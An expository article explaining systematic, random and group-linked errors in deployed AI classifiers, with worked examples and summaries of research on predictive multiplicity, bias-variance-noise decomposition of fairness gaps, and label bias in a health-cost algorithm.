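# Systematic and Random Errors in Deployed AI Systems, and What They Mean for Fairness

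## What makes an error systematic, random or linked to a group

A systematic error in an AI system recurs, in the same direction, whenever the same conditions recur. A random error varies by chance from case to case, or from one run of the system to the next, and tends to average out. A group-linked error is one whose rate, size or direction differs between groups of people, such as women and men or older and younger patients. Group-linked errors are often systematic, but they can also be random for each person. For example, a system that reads medical scans may make errors purely by chance and still make them more often for one group of patients.

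### From a kitchen scale to a classifier

The terms "systematic error" and "random error" come from the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's standard dictionary, defines systematic error as the part of the error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and the JCGM notes that practitioners generally assume its average is zero.

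A bag of flour weighs exactly 1,000 grams, but a kitchen scale reads 1,018, 1,023, 1,019, 1,022 and 1,018 grams in five weighings. The average is 1,020, so the scale seems to read about 20 grams heavy, and individual readings vary by a few grams around that average. DePaul University's *Ideal Measurement Model* describes each reading as the sum of the true value, a random error and a bias. More weighings would give a more precise estimate of the bias but would not remove it.

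The owner can subtract the 20 grams once they are known. According to *Appendix D1. Terminology* (1994), a guide from NIST, the US national measurement laboratory, such a correction is never complete, because systematic error is strictly the average of infinitely many readings minus the true value, and nobody can take infinitely many readings. The owner also needs a bag of known weight to discover the offset. Weighing an unknown bag a thousand times would show how much the readings scatter, but not how far their average is from the true weight. For an AI system that reads scans, a biopsy result or some other trusted record of who was really ill serves the same purpose as the bag of known weight.

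A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes such as "disease" and "no disease", typically by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. The same error in the score is much more likely to change the result for a person near the threshold than for a person far above it. Suppose a scan reader flags every patient who scores 50 or more. One patient's scan should score 52 and another's should score 60, but each reading carries a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The system will miss the first patient in about 31% of readings and the second in fewer than 1%. If a systematic error also makes every score 3 points too low, the miss rates rise to 60% and 4%.

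Because of the threshold, random errors also cancel out less fully than they do on the scale. A patient whom the system would have flagged anyway gains nothing from an upward error but may go undiagnosed because of a downward one. Repeating the reading helps only if each reading is more likely to be right than wrong. If a clinic takes three independent readings and goes with the majority, the miss rate for the patient at 52 falls from 31% to 23%. With the 3-point fault in place, the same method raises the miss rate from 60% to 65%.

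Something similar happens in training data. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, observe that errors in large datasets tend to run in different directions and so largely cancel out. But badly calibrated sensors produce errors that all run in the same direction, so they don't cancel out and the model learns them.

All of these errors are usually called "bias", which causes confusion because the word has several meanings. NIST's *Bias, Statistical*, a lexicon entry, defines it as a systematic tendency for measurements to land above or below the true value. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, defines bias in AI as a systematic deviation in a model's predictions for some data points or groups compared with others. The first definition compares results with the truth, while the second compares them with each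 other. A scale that reads 20 grams heavy for every customer is therefore biased in the statistical sense, even though it treats all customers alike. Emory and Grossman distinguish both meanings from bias in the legal sense of discrimination, using the example of a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses the die cheats the other players, but students who build one for a class exercise with their teacher's permission wrong nobody.

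### Counting errors

In a hypothetical screening programme for 1,000 people, 100 have the disease. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the condition or outcome, is 10%. The system flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 45 of the 900 healthy ones.

The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of people with the condition whom the system fails to flag, here 10 in 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags, here 45 in 900, or 5%. A third of the 135 people flagged are healthy, but that share has a different denominator from the false positive rate. Even good references mix the two up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged, which statisticians usually call the false discovery rate.

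A system's scores are calibrated if outcomes occur about as often as the scores predict, and comparing groups means checking whether this holds within each one. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, roughly 20 of them should have it. Calibration matters most when a system forecasts the future, because it is harder to call any single forecast wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a phone is either right or wrong when it tries to recognise its owner's face, whereas a tool that gives each of ten defendants a 70% chance of reoffending may be accurate even if three of them never do.

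The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools define it in much the same way (American Legal Publishing). For example, if a benefit goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.74 (Raghavan and Kim, 2024). Under the guidelines of the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a larger gap may not count as evidence if it is based on too few people, and a smaller gap may still be significant.

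The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, and the plan has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, without changing other agencies' use of the guidelines. Whatever the rule's legal status, the impact ratio measures selections without accounting for who deserved to be selected. A ratio of 0.74 can therefore come from an accurate system where base rates differ or an inaccurate one where they are equal.

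### Three questions about any error

Some errors average out over many cases. A lender's model might rate half the borrowers too high and the other half too low by the same amount. The lender's forecast of its total losses would then be about right, even though every borrower has the wrong score.

An error is linked to a group if its rate differs between groups. To check for this, Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, explain that we should compare people with the same true outcome. In lending, for instance, we could compare the approval rates of women and men who would in fact repay. Averaging over each group's members evens out the random mistakes and leaves the systematic pattern. The choice of groups matters a great deal, because an audit that compares women with men, and then separately compares racial groups, can overlook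 a harm that falls on Black women in particular.

Does it fall on the same person each time? No group average can answer that. It takes repeated results for the same people.

An example shows how much the answers can differ. Two groups, A and B, each contain 1,000 people with a disease. Three systems each test everyone three times, and each system misses 200 of the 2,000 sick people (10%) in every round.

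- The *even* system misses a fresh random 10% of each group at every test.
- The *uneven* system misses a fresh random 5% of group A and a fresh random 15% of group B.
- The *fixed* system misses the same 100 people in each group every time.

| System | Group | Misses at each test | People missed at least once in three tests | People missed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | A | 100 | 271 | 1 |
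| Even | B | 100 | 271 | 1 |
| Uneven | A | 50 | 143 | 0.1 |
| Uneven | B | 150 | 386 | 3.4 |
| Fixed | A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed | B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The figures for the even and uneven systems are averages, calculated by multiplying probabilities. With a 10% chance of a miss on each test, the chance of three misses is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Every system makes 600 misses across the three tests. In each group, the even system's 300 misses are spread over about 271 people, nearly all of whom get a correct result on another test, while the fixed system's 300 misses fall on 100 people who get a wrong result on all three.

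An auditor who tests everyone once and compares the two groups will detect the uneven system but won't be able to tell the even and fixed systems apart, because both miss 10% of cases in each group. Only repeat tests show the difference, which matters greatly to patients. If the even system misses the disease, a second test has a 90% chance of finding it, while the fixed system will miss it again. Which system treats people more fairly is a moral question that can't be answered from the error counts alone.

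Repeating the test in the uneven system widens the relative gap between the groups but reduces the harm. A sick person in group B is three times as likely as one in group A to be missed by a single test, and 27 times as likely to be missed by all three. But only three or four people in group B are missed all three times, and practically none in group A. Whether a particular patient is missed is a matter of chance, but group B's 15% miss rate is not due to chance and will recur at the next test.

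The 100 people whom the fixed system misses may have something in common, such as dense tissue that hides a tumour. They would then form an unrecorded group, and the system would probably miss new patients with the same tissue too. But the 100 may also have nothing in common, which makes it harder to explain why the system keeps missing the same people.

### How chance in training becomes fixed in use

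Whether an error is systematic, random or linked to a group depends on how developers build the system. They train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit a set of examples, and then they usually freeze it. The FDA calls such a model "locked", meaning that it gives the same output every time it receives the same input.

Training involves a lot of chance. A model's internal numbers typically start at random values, and the examples arrive in a random order, so two models trained on the same dataset can disagree about the same case, as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out. The dataset is also partly a matter of chance, since it holds whichever patients or borrowers happened to be in the records. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) therefore treats the finished model as a random draw, and adds that it is often trivial to build a second model that performs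 almost identically except on one individual. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, which *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes as near-equally accurate models giving conflicting predictions for the same person.

Suppose a developer could have ended up with any of ten equally accurate models, and nine of them would detect the disease in a certain patient's scan. Before training, the patient's risk of a miss is one in ten. If the developer ships the tenth model, it will miss the disease every time it reads that scan. Similarly, a factory may set the springs in its kitchen scales slightly wrong at random, so that the errors average out over a year's production, but a household that buys a scale that reads too high will get readings that are too high every time. NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty* says that in measurement generally, a "random" component can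 become a "systematic" one when the quantity enters the calculation in a different way.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) concludes that relying on a single medical model exposes some patients to arbitrary predictions. It finds that combining several models, and withholding an answer when they disagree, reduces the conflict and improves accuracy. This remedy works on the error that comes from chance in training, which statisticians call variance and distinguish from bias and noise. If all the models learned the same bias from the same skewed records, they will agree on the same wrong predictions, so combining them will not remove that error.

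Gaps between groups can also arise by chance. *Same Model, Different People* summarises work by Ganesh and colleagues, who found that measures of group fairness varied substantially between training runs and traced the variation to randomness in training. A developer could run the same program twice and get a noticeably fairer model the second time. Once the developer deploys one of the two models, its gap applies to everyone it is used to assess.

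A frozen model nearly always repeats its errors, but there are exceptions. A second scan of the same patient may differ slightly because the patient has moved or the machine's settings have changed, and this can push a score near the threshold across it. A patient whose score is badly wrong will probably get the same wrong answer again. When a company retrains its model, some people's results change without any gain in accuracy, which the industry calls churn, and the errors then affect different people.

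Generative models, which produce text or images, are a partial exception. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and commonly uses these probabilities to pick one at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. The probabilities don't change unless the model or the question does. A user who asks a yes-or-no question several times and takes the more frequent answer will usually get the right one if the model answers wrongly in 30% of runs, but the wrong one if it does so in 70%.

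## Splitting an error gap into bias, variance and noise

When a system makes more errors for one group than for another, the remedy depends on where the extra errors come from. The model may be too simple to fit the group, it may have learned from too few of the group's members, or its inputs may hold too little information about them. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, set out an early method for telling these causes apart. They applied Pedro Domingos's method of splitting a model's error into bias, variance and noise to the gap in error between two groups.

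### The three parts of an error

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days its patients will stay. Among patients with identical records, half stay four days and half stay six. The best prediction for all of them is five days, which is always off by one day, so its squared error is 1. This error is the noise, and no model that uses the same records can do better on average.

Suppose the hospital could train its model on many different samples of past patients. Half of the resulting models predict a stay of six days for these patients, and half predict eight, so the average prediction is seven. The bias is the squared difference between this average and the best possible prediction of five days, or 2 × 2 = 4. The variance is the average squared difference between each model's prediction and the average prediction, or 1. Adding the bias, the variance and the noise of 1 gives an expected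 squared error of 6. Listing the cases gives the same answer. A prediction of six days is wrong by two days or by none, and a prediction of eight is wrong by four days or by two, so the squared errors are 4, 0, 16 and 4, which average 6.

Chen and colleagues average each part over all the members of a group. They prove that a group's expected error is the sum of its noise, its bias and its variance, so that the gap between groups A and B is:

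gap = | (noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B) |

The vertical bars mean that the sign of the total is ignored. "Expected" means averaged over all the training samples the developer might have drawn, so the gap of any one deployed model may be larger or smaller.

A difference in bias usually means the model is too rigid for one of the groups, for example because it fits a straight line to outcomes that follow a curve. Variance tends to be higher for a group with few or very varied members in the training data, if the model is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in that data. Noise differs when the inputs predict the outcome better in one group than in the other, as can happen when a lender has little credit history for some borrowers.

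The arithmetic is more complicated for yes-or-no predictions, where the usual measure is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The "average" prediction is then the majority vote of the models. If the majority agrees with the best possible prediction, variance adds to the error. If it disagrees, variance reduces the error, because any model that departs from the majority makes the best possible prediction. The theorem therefore gives variance a weight of +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The weight on noise is twice the share of models that make the best possible prediction, minus one.

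For example, suppose that 80% of patients with a certain kind of scan have a disease. The best possible prediction is "disease", and the noise is 0.2. If 70% of the models predict disease, the bias is 0, the variance is 0.3 and the weight on the noise is 0.4, so the error is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. If only 30% of the models predict disease, the bias is 1, the variance counts as −0.3 and the weight on the noise is −0.4, so the error is 1 − 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.62. If every model made the majority prediction, the error would fall to 0.2 in the first case but rise to 0.8 in the second. The same kind of split works for false positive and false negative rates.

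### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table shows squared errors for group A and for two versions of group B. The gap is 0.06 in both versions.

| Group | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| B, high variance | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| B, high noise | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In the high-variance version, more records from group B would help. In many simple models, variance is inversely proportional to the number of records, so tripling B's records would cut its variance from 0.09 to 0.03 and close the gap.

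In the high-noise version, unlimited data on both groups and a perfectly flexible model would reduce A's error only to 0.10 and B's only to 0.16. Both groups would get better predictions, but the gap would still be 0.06. Extra data on B alone could narrow the gap by at most 0.03, and only while the developer left avoidable errors in A's predictions. To reduce the noise, the developer has to measure something new about group B, such as a blood test result that distinguishes patients whose records now look alike.

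Chen and colleagues prove the general result (Proposition 1) that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected errors in both only if it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. This is because equal errors require a difference in bias or variance that cancels the difference in noise, and the best possible predictor has no bias or variance.

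Without new information, then, equalizing errors means giving some people worse predictions than necessary. Some fairness methods do this by replacing part of the better-served group's predictions with random ones, which raises that group's variance. Chen and colleagues consider this unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. They think trading one kind of error for another makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more.

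Two groups can also have equal error rates for different reasons. Suppose group A has noise of 0.10 and variance of 0.09, group B has noise of 0.16 and variance of 0.03, and both have bias of 0.02. Each group's total is 0.21, so an audit finds no gap. If the developer then collects enough data to remove the variance, the error falls to 0.12 for group A and 0.18 for group B. Both groups are better off, but there is now a gap of 0.06.

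Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, object that collecting more data is often too slow, too expensive or impossible, for example in self-driving cars and education. They study predictions of quantities, such as a patient's healthcare spending, and derive an upper limit on the error gap. The limit depends on how differently the true outcomes are distributed in the two groups, and on how far the model's average prediction differs between members of the two groups who have the same true outcome. A developer can't change the first but can train the model to shrink the second, using only existing data. On five benchmark datasets, training methods based on this idea narrowed the gap while largely preserving the models' predictive power. By Proposition 1, however, where noise causes the gap, such a method can close it completely only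 by leaving avoidable errors in the predictions for the better-served group.

### Estimating the parts from real data

A developer usually has only one dataset, and the three parts are not visible in it. Variance is the easiest to estimate, by retraining the model on random resamples of the data and checking how much its predictions change. To find out what more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues use learning curves. They train the model on larger and larger subsets, measure each group's error at each size, and fit a curve of this form:

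error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training records. The first term shrinks as n grows, so the curve flattens at δ. In the example above, group A's curve would flatten at 0.12. Group B's would flatten at 0.12 in the high-variance version and at 0.18 in the high-noise version. The developer can therefore estimate the benefit of more data before paying for it.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. The first contains census records for 32,561 adults, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. It wrongly predicted high earnings for 11.1% of the lower-earning men and 3.3% of the lower-earning women. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in miss rates shrank by 40%, and the fitted curves suggest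 that it would settle at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. The gap in false positive rates would settle at about 8 points, roughly its current size. More records of the same kind would therefore narrow the gap in miss rates but not the gap in false positive rates.

The researchers also looked for subgroups with an unusually wide gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but only 15.7% of the high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the available data may explain men's pay in these jobs better than women's, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

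In the second dataset, the task was to predict which of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital would die there, using clinical notes from their first 48 hours. Error rates differed between five ethnic groups. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, even though they made up only about 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "other". The learning curves indicated that more notes would not fix these differences, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding lab results and more detailed medical histories.

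The third task was to predict the ratings in 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the squared error was 0.358 for these reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. This time the two groups' curves flattened at almost the same level, so noise was an unlikely cause. When the researchers fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and gradually added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

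Separating bias from noise is much harder. A learning curve flattens at a level that includes both, so the developer can't tell from it whether to try a more flexible model or look for new measurements. Direct estimates of noise depend heavily on the method. For the men in the census data, one method put the noise between 10% and 19% and another between 0.1% and 4%, though both gave a higher upper limit for men than for women. The fitted curves are also unreliable. In the book-review task, they flattened at a squared error of about 0.001, which implausibly suggests that a model trained on enough reviews could predict the ratings almost perfectly from the text.

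Comparing two models is easier because, in squared error, the noise is the same for both. Once the developer has estimated each model's variance, any remaining difference between their errors comes from bias.

The method also treats the recorded outcomes as true. If the records for one group are consistently wrong in one direction, as arrest records may be, the "best possible prediction" will reproduce that error and still count as having no bias.

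### Variance as arbitrariness

For the person concerned, variance means that a decision may depend on which other people happened to be in the training sample. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this with what they call self-consistency: the probability that two models, trained in the same way on different samples, agree about a given person. If B₀ of B models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", the formula is:

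self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

Cooper and colleagues typically used 101 models. If all of them agree, self-consistency is 1. A split of 91 to 10 gives 0.82, and a split of 51 to 50 gives the minimum of about 0.495. The formula doesn't use the true outcome, so a person whom every model gets wrong still scores 1.

To get the 101 models, they set aside some of the data for testing and drew 101 random samples, with replacement, from the rest. They trained one model on each sample and compared the models' predictions for the same test cases, then repeated the procedure with ten different splits of the data. They used several types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks. Their datasets included COMPAS, a much-studied set of records on US defendants, the census income data that Chen and colleagues had used, and German and Taiwanese credit records. They also used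 three newer Californian census tasks and mortgage applications from 2017, with 244,107 from New York and 576,978 from Texas.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, which made their predictions almost as arbitrary as a coin toss. The pattern was almost identical for white and non-white defendants. Predictions were more consistent overall in the census data, where most people scored above 0.9, but they were clearly less consistent for men than for women.

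Cooper and colleagues then reduced the variance by taking a majority vote of the models and withholding a prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 have to agree for a prediction to be made. In a second version, they applied the same rule to combined models, each of which was itself a majority vote. The second version withholds fewer predictions. The table shows what happened to some of the gaps between groups, in percentage points.

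| Data and type of model | Gap | Average of single models | Vote with withholding | Two-stage vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | False positives, by race | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Census income, random forest | Misses, by sex | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, random forest | Misses, by ethnicity | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Voting did not reliably shrink the gaps. More strikingly, two of them were already small when averaged over many single models. Individual models varied widely, and on COMPAS their error rates for each group differed radically. A researcher who trains only a few models can easily get one with a large gap, and then credit a fairness method with removing it. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the standard datasets are close to fair after accounting for variance, with the census income data as one of two exceptions.

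Averaging over models doesn't remove every gap that comes from variance, though. If predictions are less consistent for group B than for group A, the variance difference in Chen and colleagues' theorem remains no matter how many single models a researcher averages over.

There are two reasons for caution about the conclusion. First, the gaps after voting exclude everyone the system withheld a prediction for. With random forests on COMPAS, the first version would exclude almost half of the defendants. In the census data, withholding affected men more than women. Withholding did remove many mistakes, since the models were wrong about nearly 40% of the people affected, compared with 17% of people overall.

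Second, the error rates look unusual. For the census data, Cooper and colleagues report average miss rates of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women, while Chen and colleagues found 38.8% and 44.8% with the same data and the same type of model. Cooper and colleagues probably counted missed high earners as a share of all men and all women, although their paper defines the rate in the usual way, as a share of high earners. About 30% of the men in the data earn over $50,000, and 38.8% of 30% is 11.6%. About 10% of the women do, and 44.8% of 10% is about 4.5%, which is close to 5.3%. By this count, women seem to do better than men because so few of them are high earners. If the COMPAS figures have the same problem, the usual false positive rates would be more than 2 points apart, because non-white defendants have a higher recorded rate of reoffending. That would weaken the claim that these datasets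 are close to fair, but not the finding that many individual predictions are arbitrary.

Cooper and colleagues also criticise measuring variance against a majority vote, as in Chen and colleagues' theorem. When the models are almost evenly split, a few extra models can reverse the majority. Self-consistency avoids this problem because it compares the models only with one another, but it can't measure how much of an error gap comes from bias or noise.

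### Equally accurate models that disagree

Cooper and colleagues changed the training data from model to model, but much smaller changes are enough to make models disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* trained 1,500 models to read medical images, including blood-cell photographs, X-rays and breast ultrasounds. It trained 50 copies of each type of model for each kind of image, differing only in the random starting values of their last layer.

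All but two of the models in the main comparison had an overall accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the best copy of their type. Yet the copies often disagreed about individual patients. The share of cases on which the 50 copies were not unanimous varied with the images and the type of model, from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasounds. The accuracy comparison found few differences partly because the test sets were small, with only 156 images in the ultrasound set. A stricter test, which compares the models' mistakes patient by patient, found many more differences. With one type of model for abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images.

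Better models disagreed less. For breast ultrasounds, a larger model raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of cases with unanimous predictions rose by 12.8 percentage points. However, all 50 copies misclassified some of the same X-rays, and combining models cannot remove such shared errors.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found milder disagreement among possible replacements for RisCanvi, a tool that has helped prison staff in Catalonia assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. Using data on about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error gaps between groups. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements concerned people near the threshold.

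Singh and Castillo also calculate the lowest possible agreement among 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time, which is roughly their basic model's error rate on new cases. Their formula gives a minimum of 54%. The actual agreement was far higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes, even though they gave very different weights to the same facts about a prisoner. A prisoner with a wrong prediction would usually have got the same one from another model in the set. The models' predictions therefore had little variance, and most of their errors must have come from bias or noise.

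Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the 78 risk scores for people on whom the models disagree, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On releases from 2019, this rule had a false positive rate of 27.8% and a miss rate of 31.1%, compared with 43.0% and 17.0% for their basic model. It would wrongly label many fewer people as high-risk but miss nearly twice as many of those who go on to reoffend.

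Models can also agree for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on income and tax history. A developer can compare models only on the cases available, so the two might still disagree about new applicants. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites work by Long and colleagues showing that group-fairness requirements can make individual predictions more arbitrary.

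A frozen model can give different answers on different hardware because computers don't all round numbers the same way as they calculate. *Same Model, Different People* tested a small language model on 204,204 decisions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. With a common lower-precision setting, 41 decisions changed on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another. Of the cases that changed on either chip, about 38% changed on both. These changes were too few to alter any verdict in the study's main fairness tests.

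Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had larger effects. In the employment task, compressing a larger language model raised the share of people it selected from 45% to 54%, and the compressed version passed a test of equal selection rates for women and men that the full-precision version had failed. When the researchers adjusted the compressed version to select as many people as the full-precision version, it also failed the test.

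## Training on a stand-in for the real target: health costs and arrests

Chen and colleagues' method treats the recorded outcomes as true, but they often aren't. A developer who wants to predict illness or crime usually has records of something related, such as medical bills or arrests, and trains the model on those instead. The recorded outcome is the label, and a label error is any difference between it and the true outcome. Label errors can be random, as when a clerk occasionally ticks the wrong box, or systematic, as when a clinic's records leave out everyone who couldn't afford to attend.

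### From true need to recorded need

Imagine two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 300 people need extra medical care, so true need is 30% in both.

If clerks flip 10% of the labels at random, the records for each group will list 30 of the 300 people in need as healthy, and 70 of the 700 healthy people as in need. Each group will then appear to have 270 + 70 = 340 people in need, or 34%. This is above the true 30% because there are more healthy people to mislabel, but the overcount is the same in both groups.

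Now suppose the records never list a healthy person as in need, but capture only 90% of the need in group A and 60% in group B, perhaps because group B lives further from a clinic. If 30% of each group needs care, the records will show 27% in group A and 18% in group B, and a model that predicts the records accurately will give the groups those average scores. A person with a 50% chance of needing care will score 45% in group A and 30% in group B. If a programme admits everyone who scores at least 40%, members of group A need a true risk of about 44% to get in, while members of group B need about 67%.

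The model can do this without data on anyone's group, as long as it has inputs that differ between the groups, such as a postcode or a history of few doctor's visits. If its inputs contained no information about how well the records capture a person's need, equally needy members of both groups would get the same score.

An audit that uses the same records will find nothing wrong. Among members of group B who score 30%, about 30% will later have a recorded need, so the scores look calibrated. If the model predicts "no need" for someone whose need was never recorded, the auditor counts the prediction as correct. Further analysis of the records won't help, because they would look the same if they were perfect and true need were 27% in group A and 18% in group B. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) warn in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that observational data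 alone can't show whether a recorded difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. The auditor needs a second measure of need that doesn't share the first one's errors.

### When random label errors mislead

Random label errors can make a model look worse than it is. Petersen and colleagues explain that a model trained on randomly mislabelled examples can still learn the correct boundary between sick and healthy patients, although it needs more examples to do so. But the test labels contain errors too, so the auditor counts a correct prediction as a mistake whenever the label is wrong.

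For example, a model might be right about 90% of patients in each of two groups. If 10% of group A's test labels are wrong at random, the model will agree with 82% of the labels (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If 20% of group B's labels are wrong, it will agree with 74%. The audit will show an 8-point gap in accuracy that doesn't exist. Something like this could happen with chest X-rays, where the labels in standard datasets are least reliable for the oldest patients.

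Random label errors can also do harm if they are more common in one group. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random in group A and 20% in group B. A true risk of p then becomes a recorded rate of 0.1 + 0.8p in group A and 0.2 + 0.6p in group B. If the model's inputs distinguish the groups, a patient with a true risk of 30% would score 34% in group A and 38% in group B. A clinic that treats everyone above 35% would treat only the patient in group B.

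### A care programme that used cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used algorithms at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

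At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

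These results are compatible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of them. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

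Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. The researchers simulated replacing white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. Both figures are the percentage of selected patients who are Black, although the paper's abstract describes them as the percentage of Black patients who would receive extra help. The simulation relied on the conditions that patients turned out to have, which is information no algorithm has in advance.

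In a more practical test, the researchers changed the target. They trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
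| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which still accounted for a large part of all spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost is a reasonable target for a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. But they note that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase some other costs, such as primary care, so avoidable costs would be a better target than total costs. Targeting avoidable costs also leads to the selection of more Black patients.

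Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each score band would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the maker and the researchers trained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. But the count includes only diagnosed conditions, so it misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Even the improved target probably understates need where access to care is worst.

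### What later work on such tools found

Replacing cost with another target doesn't guarantee accurate scores for every group. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) examined a model used to predict hospital admissions at a University of California medical centre in Sacramento, using data on 114,311 people from 2020 to 2022. Compared with its predictions for white patients, the model's predictions were too low for African American, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and multiracial patients. They were also too low for people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Because the model mispredicted the recorded outcome itself, an ordinary calibration check could find the fault. UC Davis Health (2025) reports that the team chose a new threshold to reduce the underprediction. A new threshold changes how many people the programme reaches,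 but not how the model ranks them.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to spot a distorted label from a small sample. The method trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimates how many records from each group the network needs to do this well. If it needs clearly different numbers for Black and white patients with the same label, the label may mean different things in the two groups.

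The researchers tried the method on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the required numbers differed between Black and white patients by a factor of about 1.4. When the label was chronic conditions instead, the difference was not statistically significant. The method is more useful for flagging a possible problem than for confirming one, because two equally sick groups may have different illnesses.

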